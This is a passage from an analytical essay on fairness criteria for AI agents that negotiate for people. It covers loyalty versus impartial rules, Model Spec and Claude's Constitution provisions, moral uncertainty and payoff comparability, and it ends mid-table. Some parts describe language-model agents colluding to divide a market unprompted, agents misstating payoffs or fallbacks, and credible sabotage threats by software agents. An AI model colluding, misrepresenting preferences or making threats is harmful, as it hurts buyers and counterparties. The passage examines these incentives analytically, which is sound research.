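The arrangement suits AI agents partly because an agent can learn its own principal's limit more easily than the other side's. In the bike example, the seller's agent can ask the seller for a lowest price, but it has to guess the buyer's highest, and the buyer has a reason to mislead it. A price of $55 gives equal gains if the buyer would pay up to $80, but if the buyer would pay up to $100, the equal-gains price is $65. A loyal agent needs only its own principal's limit to know which offers to refuse.

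Loyalty also makes an agent easier to hold to account. If a loyal agent sells the bike for $40, the seller can ask whether it tried for more. An impartial agent could reply that the buyer needed the money, which the seller would have trouble checking.

OpenAI adds an argument about power in a 2026 essay on its approach to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to a welfare criterion, since a developer that built one into its agents would be deciding how millions of people divide their gains.

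### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about the other party

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other parties, whose interests Claude should only give weight to. These other parties can include an AI agent negotiating for a different person, even if that agent is another instance of Claude. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they turn adversarial.

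This passage gives no rule for dividing the gains. "Considerate" might mean only that Claude should be polite, or that it shouldn't charge $79 to a buyer who let slip that they would pay $80. Askell and colleagues also rank ethical behaviour above helpfulness when the two conflict, but the passage doesn't settle whether driving a hard bargain is ever unethical.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", with a duty to avoid serious harm to users or others. Quoted text and tool outputs had no authority over the assistant, and this rule presumably applied to most messages from another side's agent. OpenAI gave developers broad latitude, trusting that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would lose out in an open market. This is a small example of leaving fairness to an institution,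 here market competition.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision has five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

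- *Faithfulness to human intent*, the foundation of the approach, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- *Harm minimisation* means staying within firm safety limits and considering what an action is likely to cause.
- *Honesty and transparency* require a model to give a true account of its knowledge, its actions and its uncertainty.
- *Human agency* means helping people to understand their options and make their own decisions.
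- *Care* includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

Several of these values could benefit a counterparty, but none specifies how to divide gains between a user and someone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The concert game would be a difficult case, because both concerts are harmless and an agent could be honest about either.

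### What loyalty leaves unsolved

Agents loyal to selfish principals reproduce the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had if both agents had cooperated.

Defenders of loyalty reply that institutions can change the payoffs. In this game, an enforceable fine of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents this way, using a "governance graph" that defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions incur costs, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The aim is to make compliance each agent's best response, so that safety doesn't depend on what the agent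 has learned to value.

Pierucci and colleagues also worry about loyal agents that cooperate too well. They cite experiments in which language-model agents divided up a market without being told to collude, although each was only pursuing its assigned goal. In a standard textbook model of collusion, two sellers have no costs, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If they compete, each sells 4 units at a price of 4. If they collude, each sells 3 units and the price rises to 6.

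| | Each seller's profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Sellers collude | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Collusion raises each seller's payoff from 16 to 18 and costs the buyers 14. An impartial criterion doesn't prevent this if the agents apply it only to the two sellers, because both sellers gain. The agents would have to count the buyers too, or obey a law against collusion.

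Fines don't settle the concert game, since neither agent has a reason to deviate once they have agreed on a concert. An institution could announce "Bach", and loyal agents would go, but whoever runs the institution would need a reason for choosing Bach and so would also have to decide which criterion to use. Defenders of loyalty can accept this and answer that a court or regulator can hear both sides, publish its reasons and compensate people who lose repeatedly, none of which a single agent can easily do in a single negotiation. This answer is weaker when agents from different countries or platforms meet and no institution has authority over both.

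Loyalty is also compatible with fairness, since a faithful agent should be fair on behalf of a principal who wants to be fair. But the agent should ask the principal first. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. Loyal agents with fair-minded principals can still face normative disagreement.

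### Fairness as a local matter

Suppose three pairs of people face the payoffs of the concert game. The first are siblings who went to Bach last time. The second are a visitor who prefers Stravinsky and a host who prefers Bach. In the third pair, the Bach enthusiast won a raffle for the right to choose. Many people would say that the first two pairs should go to Stravinsky and the third to Bach. None of the criteria can give all of these answers, because they depend only on payoffs and, in some cases, the fallback, which are the same for all three pairs. Economists call this restriction *welfarism*.

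A defender of a single criterion could say that the payoffs actually differ, because the host would feel bad about dragging a guest to Bach. But if the payoffs already include everyone's sense of what is fair, much less of the judgment about fairness depends on the criterion.

Existing institutions use different principles to allocate scarce goods such as kidneys and university places, as Jon Elster described in *Local Justice* (1992). Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They doubt that preferences capture everything people value, and they reject the goal of aligning AI with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. They argue that each system should instead meet the normative standards of its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. On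 this account, a purchasing agent and a mediator should behave differently even when the payoffs are the same.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) argue that people mostly decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and that others enforce the answer through approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues (2025) compare society to a patchwork quilt and reject the assumption that rational people would eventually converge on one morality. They recommend that designers plan for lasting disagreement by letting communities customise their systems and by spreading authority across many centres.

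Local norms work badly between strangers. Suppose agent 1 comes from a community where the person who cares most gets to choose, and agent 2 from one where newcomers defer to whoever lives nearest the hall, in this case agent 2's principal. Each agent follows its own community's norm, so one goes to Bach, the other goes to Stravinsky, and both principals get 0. AI agents may often face this situation because they can deal with far more strangers than a person can.

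The usual reply is that strangers develop norms too. Medieval merchants from different cities settled disputes by shared trading customs, and an online marketplace can publish house rules that every agent accepts on entry. This is a good answer where agents trade regularly, but norms take time to develop, and somebody has to draft the house rules.

Some local norms are also unjust, such as a custom of charging foreigners double. Leibo and colleagues could say that people criticise such customs from the standpoint of neighbouring communities and don't need a neutral one. Many reforms do seem to happen this way, but this argument gives little guidance to an agent that has to decide today whether to charge a foreigner double.

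Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to strict rules for the related reason that rules often fail to anticipate the situation. But they make exceptions, including when a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Negotiation looks like one of these cases, because if an agent's idea of a fair price depends on the relationship between the parties, the other side has an incentive to falsely claim to be an old friend.

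### Acting on uncertainty about the criterion

An agent could also be uncertain about which criterion is right. Suppose it gives a credence (a subjective probability) of 60% to the utilitarian sum and 40% to maximin. If it followed only the more likely criterion, its credence in maximin would never affect its choices. Philosophers have proposed two main ways to take both criteria into account.

An agent that is unsure which criterion is right could treat each criterion's ranking as a set of scores and maximise the expected score, which philosophers call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. In the concert game, with a weight of 0.6 on the sum of payoffs and 0.4 on the other criterion, Bach gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and Stravinsky gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. But the scores have no common unit, so the choice can depend on how each criterion is scaled. If the agent replaces the sum with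 the average payoff, which ranks the concerts the same way, it switches to Stravinsky, which gets 2 while Bach gets 1.9.

A criterion can also determine the agent's choice when the agent gives it very little credence, if the stakes under that criterion are large enough. In the treatment example, a thousand people lose 50 each so that one person can gain 0.01. An agent that is almost certain of maximin, with a credence of one in a million in the sum, would still refuse the treatment, because the sum's score falls by about 50,000 and maximin's rises by only 0.01. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. Here it prevents a bad decision, but a mistaken criterion with large numbers would override the others in the same way.

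Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore the other approach in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine that different parts of the agent each believe in one moral theory and bargain with one another, with more weight for theories in which the agent has more credence. A weighted Nash product then picks the outcome. Because the Nash product is scale invariant, it makes no difference whether utilitarians use the sum or the average. But bargaining needs a fallback, and it's unclear what happens if the parts of a single mind fail to agree. In the concert game with a shared coin, the choice of fallback changes the result completely:

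| How the agent combines 60% sum and 40% maximin | Choice |
|---|---|
| Follow the likelier criterion | Bach |
| Expected score, using the sum | Bach |
| Expected score, using the average | Stravinsky |
| Bargaining, where failure means missing each other | Stravinsky |
| Bargaining, where failure gives each criterion its less favoured concert | Bach with probability 60% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the better approach overall.

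An agent that is unsure about criteria should presumably also be unsure about the rows of this table. It could assign credences to the rows, but then it would need a method for combining those credences, and it could be unsure about that method too, and so on without end. In *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty*, Philip Trammell (2021) proves that the higher-order judgments converge under certain conditions, one of which is that the scores at each level are meaningful quantities. An agent that doubts this condition can't rely on the proof. In practice, a designer will stop the regress by picking a method.

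Once the designer has combined several criteria, weighting each by the credence it receives, the agent may have a single impartial criterion after all. Suppose there are two parties, and the agent gives 60% credence to the sum of payoffs and 40% to the smallest payoff. It then maximises the smaller payoff plus 0.6 times the larger one. This is a generalised Gini rule, one of the compromises between the sum and leximin. Defenders of moral uncertainty can answer that the weights in an ordinary Gini rule are fixed, while credences should change when the agent or its designer encounters a good argument. An uncertain agent also has less reason to insist on its own criterion when it meets an agent with a different one.

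### No criterion still means some division

Agents whose developer gives them no criterion will still divide gains in some regular way. If the seller of the broken bike in Project Deal would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid as much as $80, the seller got 70% of the gain when the stronger model represented them and 16% when the weaker one did.

A possible reply draws on Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that a distribution is just if it arises from just holdings through voluntary exchange, whatever its pattern. On this view, nobody wronged the seller who got $38, who had agreed to let an agent bargain for them and preferred selling the bike to keeping it. The reply is more convincing for a town full of independent brokers than for a company whose model handles millions of deals. Such a company can measure the pattern and change it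 by retraining the model, so it bears some responsibility if it leaves the pattern unchanged.

A defender of loyalty might then recommend better representation for the weaker side, much as courts appoint lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, agents who are equally capable and patient reach an agreement close to the Nash solution. Equal representation could therefore produce roughly the outcome that is best by one of the impartial criteria, without any agent aiming for it.

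## Whether payoffs can be compared, and what agents gain by misstating them

Equal representation leads to roughly the Nash solution whatever scale each party uses for its payoffs. The other criteria depend on the scales. Suppose agent 2's developer multiplies all of agent 2's payoffs by five. The principal's preferences have not changed, but Bach is now worth (4, 5) and Stravinsky (2, 10). Maximizing the sum now selects Stravinsky instead of Bach, by 12 to 9. Equal gains now selects Bach instead of Stravinsky, because agent 1 has the smaller gain at both concerts and does better at Bach. The Nash product becomes five times as large for every outcome, so a fair coin is still best.

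Adding a constant has different effects. The last row below adds 10 to all of agent 2's payoffs, including its fallback.

| Agent 2's payoffs | Sum | Equal gains | Leximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bach | Stravinsky | Stravinsky | Fair coin |
| Multiplied by 5 | Stravinsky | Bach | Bach | Fair coin |
| Raised by 10 | Bach | Stravinsky | Bach | Fair coin |

### What each criterion needs to know

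d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the sum requires comparable *differences* (who gains more), while leximin requires comparable *levels* (who is worse off). Equal gains also requires comparable differences, since it compares gains over the fallback. Leximin gives the same answer after any change of scale that preserves the order of all payoffs across both parties. For example, if every 2 becomes a 3 and 0, 1 and 4 stay the same, leximin still picks Stravinsky, now worth (3, 3), but the sum switches from Bach to Stravinsky, by 6 to 5.

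Leximin may not need less information than criteria that compare gains, although judging who is worse off seems easier than judging who gains more and by how much. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought the first judgment was no less demanding once people can make comparisons at all. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* goes further and argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare utility levels can also compare differences. If that is right, a designer has to defend leximin on moral grounds rather than by claiming that it needs less information.

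Even when both levels and differences of payoffs can be compared between agents, few rules are available. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a theorem for groups of three or more. If a ranking is impartial, satisfies strong Pareto and separability, meets a minimal equity condition and uses only levels and differences, then it is either leximin or a rule that agrees with the sum whenever the totals differ. Compromises such as α-fairness also require payoffs to have a meaningful zero. At α = 2, for example, the formula ranks Stravinsky above Bach, but adding 10 to every payoff reverses the ranking.

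Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, shows how restrictive it is to assume that only the levels and differences of payoffs have meaning. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Under this assumption, it must also treat (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), because rescaling both agents' payoffs in the same way turns the first comparison into the others. Such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

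With no comparisons between parties, the position is worse. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable method can turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one thing to another doesn't help unless the measurements are comparable between people. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, no ranking of payoffs can be impartial, favour whatever everyone prefers and also be unaffected by each party's choice of scale. The concert game gives a short proof for two parties:

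1. Impartiality makes (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally good.
2. Doubling agent 1's payoffs turns this pair into (4, 1) and (2, 2), so Bach and Stravinsky must be equally good.
3. Replacing agent 1's payoffs $u$ with $3u-1$ and agent 2's with $u/2+1$ turns the original pair into (5, 1.5) and (2, 2), so these must be equally good too.
4. It follows that (5, 1.5) is only as good as (4, 1), although both parties prefer it.

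The Nash product avoids this result because it uses a third outcome, the fallback. Agent 1's gain over the fallback is twice as large from Bach as from Stravinsky, and agent 2's is half as large, whatever scale each agent's payoffs are on. The ranking depends only on these ratios, and since 2 × ½ = 1, the concerts tie. However, the fallback now affects the choice, which gives agents a reason to tamper with it.

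### Whose payoffs count

Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that are meaningful but hard to make. The distinction matters for AI agents because it is hard to see what "agent 2 gains more than agent 1 loses" could mean if it refers to the agents' own rewards. If a developer multiplies an agent's reward by five, the same behaviour is still optimal, and no fact about the agent makes one scale the right one. An agent built on a language model may have only written instructions and no numerical payoffs.

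The same statement is ordinary when it is about the principals. People often judge that a concert matters more to one friend than to another, and these judgments are meaningful even though they can be wrong. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Nearly everyone would say it obviously could not, without needing an exact scale.

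Counting agents instead of principals would also reward people for running more copies. Suppose agent 2's principal sends two identical agents. The sum is then 6 for both concerts, and a third copy would make Stravinsky's sum higher. Copying also changes which agreement the Nash product selects, although rescaling payoffs does not. With two copies, the product is $(2+2p)(2-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of Bach. This is largest at $p=0$, so one extra copy moves the agreement from a fair coin to Stravinsky every time. Leximin isn't affected, since a copy doesn't change the smallest payoff.

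Rough comparisons between principals' payoffs are often enough. In the concert game, the sum is higher for Bach if a unit of agent 2's payoff is worth less than two units of agent 1's, and higher for Stravinsky if it is worth more. A designer who is confident that a unit of agent 2's payoff is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units of agent 1's can conclude that Bach has the higher sum without knowing the exact rate. Sen proposed ranking outcomes using a range of rates, and leaving a pair unranked when different rates in the range would rank it differently.

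Surveys can supply some of the information needed to compare payoffs. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* suggests that people who rate their happiness out of 10 take 10 to be the most that anyone feels and treat each point as the same amount. It sets out four conditions under which such ratings are comparable on average, including that happiness comes in units and that people use the scale in the same way over time. Ratings that are comparable on average are useful for comparing large groups, but less useful to an agent in a single negotiation with only one person on each side.

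The two sides may also make different comparisons. Suppose agent 1's developer thinks a unit for agent 2's principal is worth one unit for agent 1's, and agent 2's developer thinks it is worth five. Averaging the rates gives 3, which favours Stravinsky. But the developers could also express the rates the other way round, as 1 and 0.2. The average is then 0.6, which corresponds to a rate of 1.67 and favours Bach. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that if the conflicting comparisons include a meaningful zero, then under mild conditions the merged payoffs must be a product of the originals raised to powers. With equal powers, the rate here would be √5, or about 2.2, whichever way the developers express it. If only levels and differences have meaning, one party's comparisons must prevail outright.

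### Money, ranges and variances

Money offers a common unit for comparing payoffs. Suppose agent 1's principal would pay $40 for Bach and $20 for Stravinsky, and agent 2's would pay $10 and $20. Bach has the higher total, $50 to $40. Then agent 2's principal inherits a fortune and would pay five times as much for either concert. Stravinsky now has the higher total, $120 to $90, although nobody's taste in music has changed. A rule that adds up willingness to pay gives more weight to the rich. This is much more troubling when the agents only use the dollar figures to decide than when the winner compensates the loser.

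Another remedy is *relative utilitarianism*, which scales each party's payoffs from 0 (its worst option) to 1 (its best) and then adds them up. In the concert game this matches Peitler's rescaling, so Bach becomes (1, 0.5) and Stravinsky (0.5, 1). These two outcomes and every coin toss between them have the same total, so the whole frontier is tied. The rule avoids the problem of scales here, but it gives no reason to choose one of these options over another.

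Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the rule by relaxing Arrow's conditions. Arrow requires a group's ranking to ignore preferences about options that aren't on the menu, and to stay the same when the menu changes. Peitler and Schlag keep one of these requirements and weaken the other, and either way the result is a sum of scaled payoffs. If they keep the first, the menu fixes each party's 0 and 1, and if they keep the second, the set of all possible options does.

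The choice of scale can change which option wins. In an example they adapt from David Pearce, option x gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but lets a fifth child die of an illness that option y would cure. If the scale covers only the menu of x and y, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. With two options, scaling to the menu is a majority vote. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

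The wider scale gives the better answer here, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag object to an earlier approach because a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the relevant options. Their own wider scale seems open to a milder form of the same objection. Suppose the possible outcomes include a festival that isn't on this year but would be worth 8 to agent 1's principal and 0 to agent 2's. This halves agent 1's scores for the concerts, and Stravinsky wins by 1.25 to 1. Agent 1 would therefore do better to claim that its principal could enjoy nothing more than Bach.

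A third method gives each party's payoffs the same variance over the listed options, so that a single extreme option has less influence than it does on a 0–1 scale. The concerts tie under this method too, but the result depends on how people list the options. If the programme offers Bach on two evenings and lists them separately, agent 1's payoffs are 4, 4, 2 and 0, and agent 2's are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Dividing each agent's payoffs by their standard deviation and adding the results gives Bach 3.83 and Stravinsky 4.03, so listing Bach twice breaks the tie in Stravinsky's favour.

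### Which lies pay

All these methods need information that each principal has and the other side lacks. In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but caution that this may be unrealistic because principals have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. The misstatement that would benefit a principal most depends on which welfare criterion the agents apply.

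If the criterion is the sum of payoffs, an agent can gain by overstating its own. Agent 2 gets Stravinsky by claiming payoffs more than twice the true ones, agent 1 can respond by doubling its own, and the exaggeration can continue without limit. The equal-gains rule instead rewards understatement. If agent 1 divides its reported payoffs by four, the rule recommends Bach every time. Leximin gives each agent a reason to claim it is worse off than it is.

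Under equal gains, a buyer's agent can gain by understating the most it would pay, and a seller's agent by overstating the least it would accept, as in ordinary haggling. In the bike example, the seller would accept $30, the buyer would pay $80 and the equal-gains price is $55. If the buyer's agent claims a limit of $60, the price falls to $45. But if the seller's agent also claims it can't go below $65, the agents find no acceptable price and lose a sale worth $50 to the two sides combined. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side knows only its own limit and a worthwhile deal isn't certain to exist, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

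Under the Nash product or 0–1 scaling, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating the overall stakes, but it can gain by misstating the relative value of the options. Suppose agent 2 claims that Bach is worth nothing to its principal. The reported payoffs are then (4, 0) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, and both rules choose Stravinsky. If agent 1 makes the matching claim about Stravinsky, the Nash product returns to a fair coin and neither agent has gained. Both could also claim that their principals would much rather stay at home than hear the other's choice, but then there may be no coin toss that both could plausibly accept.

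Fees can make lying unprofitable when payoffs are in money. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each party for the loss its report causes the others. With the original dollar values, agent 2 could still get Stravinsky by claiming that it is worth $50, but it would pay the $20 that agent 1's principal loses for a true gain of only $10. The fees must go to an outsider, because agent 1 would profit from exaggerating its loss if it received them. If both agents are honest, agent 1 pays $10 for Bach, which uses up the entire $10 by which Bach's total exceeds Stravinsky's.

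If agents meet often, a simpler option is to give each a fixed budget of points to spread over many decisions. Claiming to care more about tonight's concert then means claiming to care less about something else. This works only if the agents face enough decisions together, and it assumes that both principals have equal stakes overall.

Training agents to be honest solves only part of the problem. An honest agent can decline to reveal its principal's limit, and it can sincerely pass on its principal's exaggeration. If the criterion counts the agents' own payoffs, the developer can train agent 2 to find Bach worthless, and agent 2 will then report this truthfully. This is another reason to count the principals' payoffs instead.

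### Fallbacks and threats

Under the Nash product, an agent can gain by changing the fallback as well as by misreporting payoffs. The table shows the agreement that results from each fallback, assuming both sides accept that fallback as the starting point.

| Fallback | What has changed | Nash product | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Nothing | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | Agent 2 has a better evening alone | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
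| (−1, 0) | Agent 2 can spoil agent 1's evening alone | (2.5, 1.75) | (2, 2) |
| (0, −1) | Agent 1 can spoil agent 2's evening alone | (4, 1) | (2.67, 1.67) |

The equal-gains outcome stays the same in the second and third rows only because agent 2 already has its favourite concert. The last row shows that threats also work under this rule, though less strongly.

The sum and leximin are calculated without the fallback, but the fallback still limits which deals are possible, because no principal has to accept a deal that is worse than having none. If agent 2's principal would get 1.5 alone, Bach every time is no longer acceptable, and the acceptable deal with the largest total is the fair coin, at 4.5. Agent 1 would then benefit, even under the sum, from making an evening alone less pleasant for agent 2's principal.

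In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each player first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The players then bargain, with the payoffs from the two threats as the fallback. Each player therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the deal and hopes never to carry it out. In the concert game, each agent's best threat is to go to its own favourite concert whatever the other does. Together these threats give (0, 0), so the agents still agree to toss a fair coin.

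Suppose agent 1 can also sabotage agent 2's evening, which would lower the payoff of agent 2's principal by 1 and that of agent 1's principal by 0.5. Threatening this moves the fallback to (−0.5, −1) and the agreement to (3.75, 1.125), so agent 1's principal gains 0.75 without any sabotage taking place. The result depends on commitment, because an agent free to reconsider after failed talks wouldn't give up 0.5 merely to do harm. People often find it hard to commit to such threats. It may be easier for software if the other side can inspect the code and see that it will carry out the threat, so Nash's assumption may fit AI agents better than it fits people.

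In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor considers a rule for parties who can pay each other, under which both sides choose fallback strategies and then split the surplus equally. A side that discovers a way to do $1,000 of harm to the other, at no cost to itself, can then demand $500 for not using it. The rule therefore rewards each side for finding new ways to hurt the other.

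Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never makes a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because everyone else swerves. If that driver had a wheel, others would start demanding that the driver take turns swerving with them. Diffractor proposes accepting only a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, so that each side would want to play its part if negotiations failed. This rules out agent 1's sabotage, because carrying it out would lower the payoff of agent 1's principal by 0.5 with no benefit in return.

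Diffractor acknowledges two big problems. A game usually has many such equilibria, and it isn't clear how to extend the rule to larger groups. The first problem is acute in the concert game. A mismatch isn't an equilibrium, so (0, 0) is no longer an allowed fallback. Bach, Stravinsky and every shared coin flip between them are all equilibria, so any of them could be the fallback. If the fallback is Bach, the agreement is Bach. The agents would have to agree on a fallback first, which is nearly the same dispute they began with.

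One reply to Diffractor's post suggests using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but notes that nobody observes this when the parties agree. A marketplace that hosts thousands of negotiations could estimate it from the ones that fail, though agents might then deliberately make their failed negotiations end worse to influence the estimate.

A later proposal on the same forum, the *ROSE value* (for "random-order surplus extraction"), gives the fallback a smaller role. In the concert game, it works as if a coin toss decided which agent may demand its favourite outcome, provided the other does no worse than its fallback. Agent 1 would demand Bach and agent 2 would demand Stravinsky, so the result is (3, 1.5). The result doesn't change if agent 1 can make agent 2's fallback worse, because agent 1 could already demand Bach. A better fallback for agent 2 matters only if it is worth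 more to agent 2 than Bach. If it were worth 1.2, agent 1 could demand Bach at most 80% of the time, and the agreement would be (2.8, 1.6).

This protects against threats to do harm whatever the other side chooses, but not against conditional threats. An agent that can ruin every option except the one it wants still gains by threatening to do so, although its gain depends on how much it wants that option, not on how much harm it could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions that favour different parties, so the agents would need another rule to choose among them.

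## What each criterion can achieve in one-shot and in repeated games

Even agents that agree on a criterion, the payoffs and the fallback may fail to reach the outcome the criterion selects. They may have no way to coordinate, or one of them may gain by breaking the agreement. Both problems are worse when the agents meet only once.

### One meeting

Suppose the concertgoers' agents can't communicate and have no shared coin. If both maximise the sum, each can work out that they should choose Bach, and they get (4, 1). Two leximin agents both choose Stravinsky. Two agents that follow the Nash product can't use it to choose between the concerts, because both have a product of 4, and any separate randomising gives a lower product. If they end up in the equilibrium where each randomises separately, they get only (4/3, 2/3). In the symmetric game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial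 criterion has the same problem, because it ranks the two concerts equally.

Any signal that both agents can see, such as the last digit of a published share index, will break the tie. A mediator can sometimes do better than a public signal by advising each side privately. In Chicken, suppose both drivers get 6 if they brake, a driver who goes straight while the other brakes gets 7 and leaves the other with 2, and a crash gives both 0. If a public coin flip decides who goes straight, each driver gets 4.5 on average. A mediator could instead choose "both brake" half the time and each of the two one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time, telling each driver only its own instruction.

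- A driver told to go straight knows that the other will brake, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by braking.
- A driver told to brake thinks the other will brake with probability 2/3. It expects 4.67 whether it brakes or goes straight, so it has no reason to disobey.

Each driver now expects 5.25. If the mediator chose "both brake" any more often, a driver told to brake would go straight instead. Only a binding contract gets both drivers the full 6.

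In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither a coin flip nor a mediator helps self-interested agents cooperate, because defecting still gives each of them a higher payoff. They need enforceable commitments, and the outcome can depend on who is able to make them. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, if only agent 1 can visibly buy a non-refundable Bach ticket before agent 2 chooses, agent 2 will also choose Bach, whatever criterion the two principals would have preferred.

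### Taking turns

If the concertgoers meet every week, they can alternate between Bach and Stravinsky. Their average payoffs are then (3, 1.5), the same as with a fair coin. Their totals no longer depend on luck, so judging them ex ante or ex post makes little difference. Other schedules give other mixtures. For example, choosing Bach every third week gives the same average payoffs as the equal-gains lottery when agent 1's principal has a fallback of 1.

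The agents still have to settle which concert comes first. If each week has a 90% chance of being followed by another, starting with Bach gives average payoffs of about (3.05, 1.47), and starting with Stravinsky gives about (2.95, 1.53). But they don't need threats to keep to the schedule, because neither gains by going to a different concert from its partner. Stastny and colleagues point out that if one agent deviates when both are supposed to choose Bach, the other can keep choosing Bach.

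### The folk theorem

Repetition can also sustain agreements that would collapse in a single meeting. A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. An equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any attainable average payoffs above both players' security levels. This result, known as the *folk theorem*, requires the players to be patient, expect to keep meeting and be able to monitor each other (Binmore 2007, *The Origins of Fair Play*).

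In the proof, the players first work out which actions produce the payoffs they want. If one of them deviates, the other holds it down to its security level from then on. A player that cares enough about the future will not give up a higher average payoff for a one-time gain.

In the concert game, agent 2 can hold agent 1 to a payoff of 4/3 by choosing Bach a third of the time, and agent 1 can hold agent 2 to 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. The agents get the same payoffs in the equilibrium where they randomise separately. Either concert, or any mixture of the two, is better for both agents, so repeated play can sustain the choice of any of the criteria. It can also sustain many wasteful outcomes. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* notes more generally that repetition makes available any outcome that players might agree on if they could write enforceable contracts,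 and that the basic problem is then to select one.

The number of rounds must also be uncertain or unlimited. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before. They therefore defect there too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

### An asymmetric prisoner's dilemma

The security levels matter more when one side has to make a sacrifice. Consider this game:

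| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so self-interested agents who meet only once get (1, 1). These payoffs are also their security levels and the natural fallback.

The sum is largest at (9, 0), where agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 won't keep cooperating for 0 when it can secure 1. If the agents reach (9, 0) in a share $q$ of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, their average payoffs are $(3+6q,\ 3-3q)$. Agent 2 gets at least 1 only if $q$ is at most 2/3, so the largest total that repeated play can approach is 8, at (7, 1).

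The Nash product of the gains over the fallback is $(2+6q)(2-3q)$, which is largest at $q=1/6$, so the agents cooperate in five rounds out of six and agent 1 defects alone in the sixth, for average payoffs of (4, 2.5). Equal gains and leximin both select (3, 3), which the agents get by cooperating in every round.

To see how stable these agreements are, suppose a shared coin decides in each round whether agent 1 may defect, and any other defection leads to mutual defection for good. If each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$, as the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* notes, so the expected number of *further* rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. An agent keeps to the agreement if

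$$\text{expected further rounds} \times \text{average gain over mutual defection} \ \ge\ \text{one-time gain from cheating}.$$

Agent 1 can gain 6 by cheating when both should cooperate, while agent 2 can never gain more than 1.

| Agreement | Average payoffs | Further rounds needed for agent 1 | Further rounds needed for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
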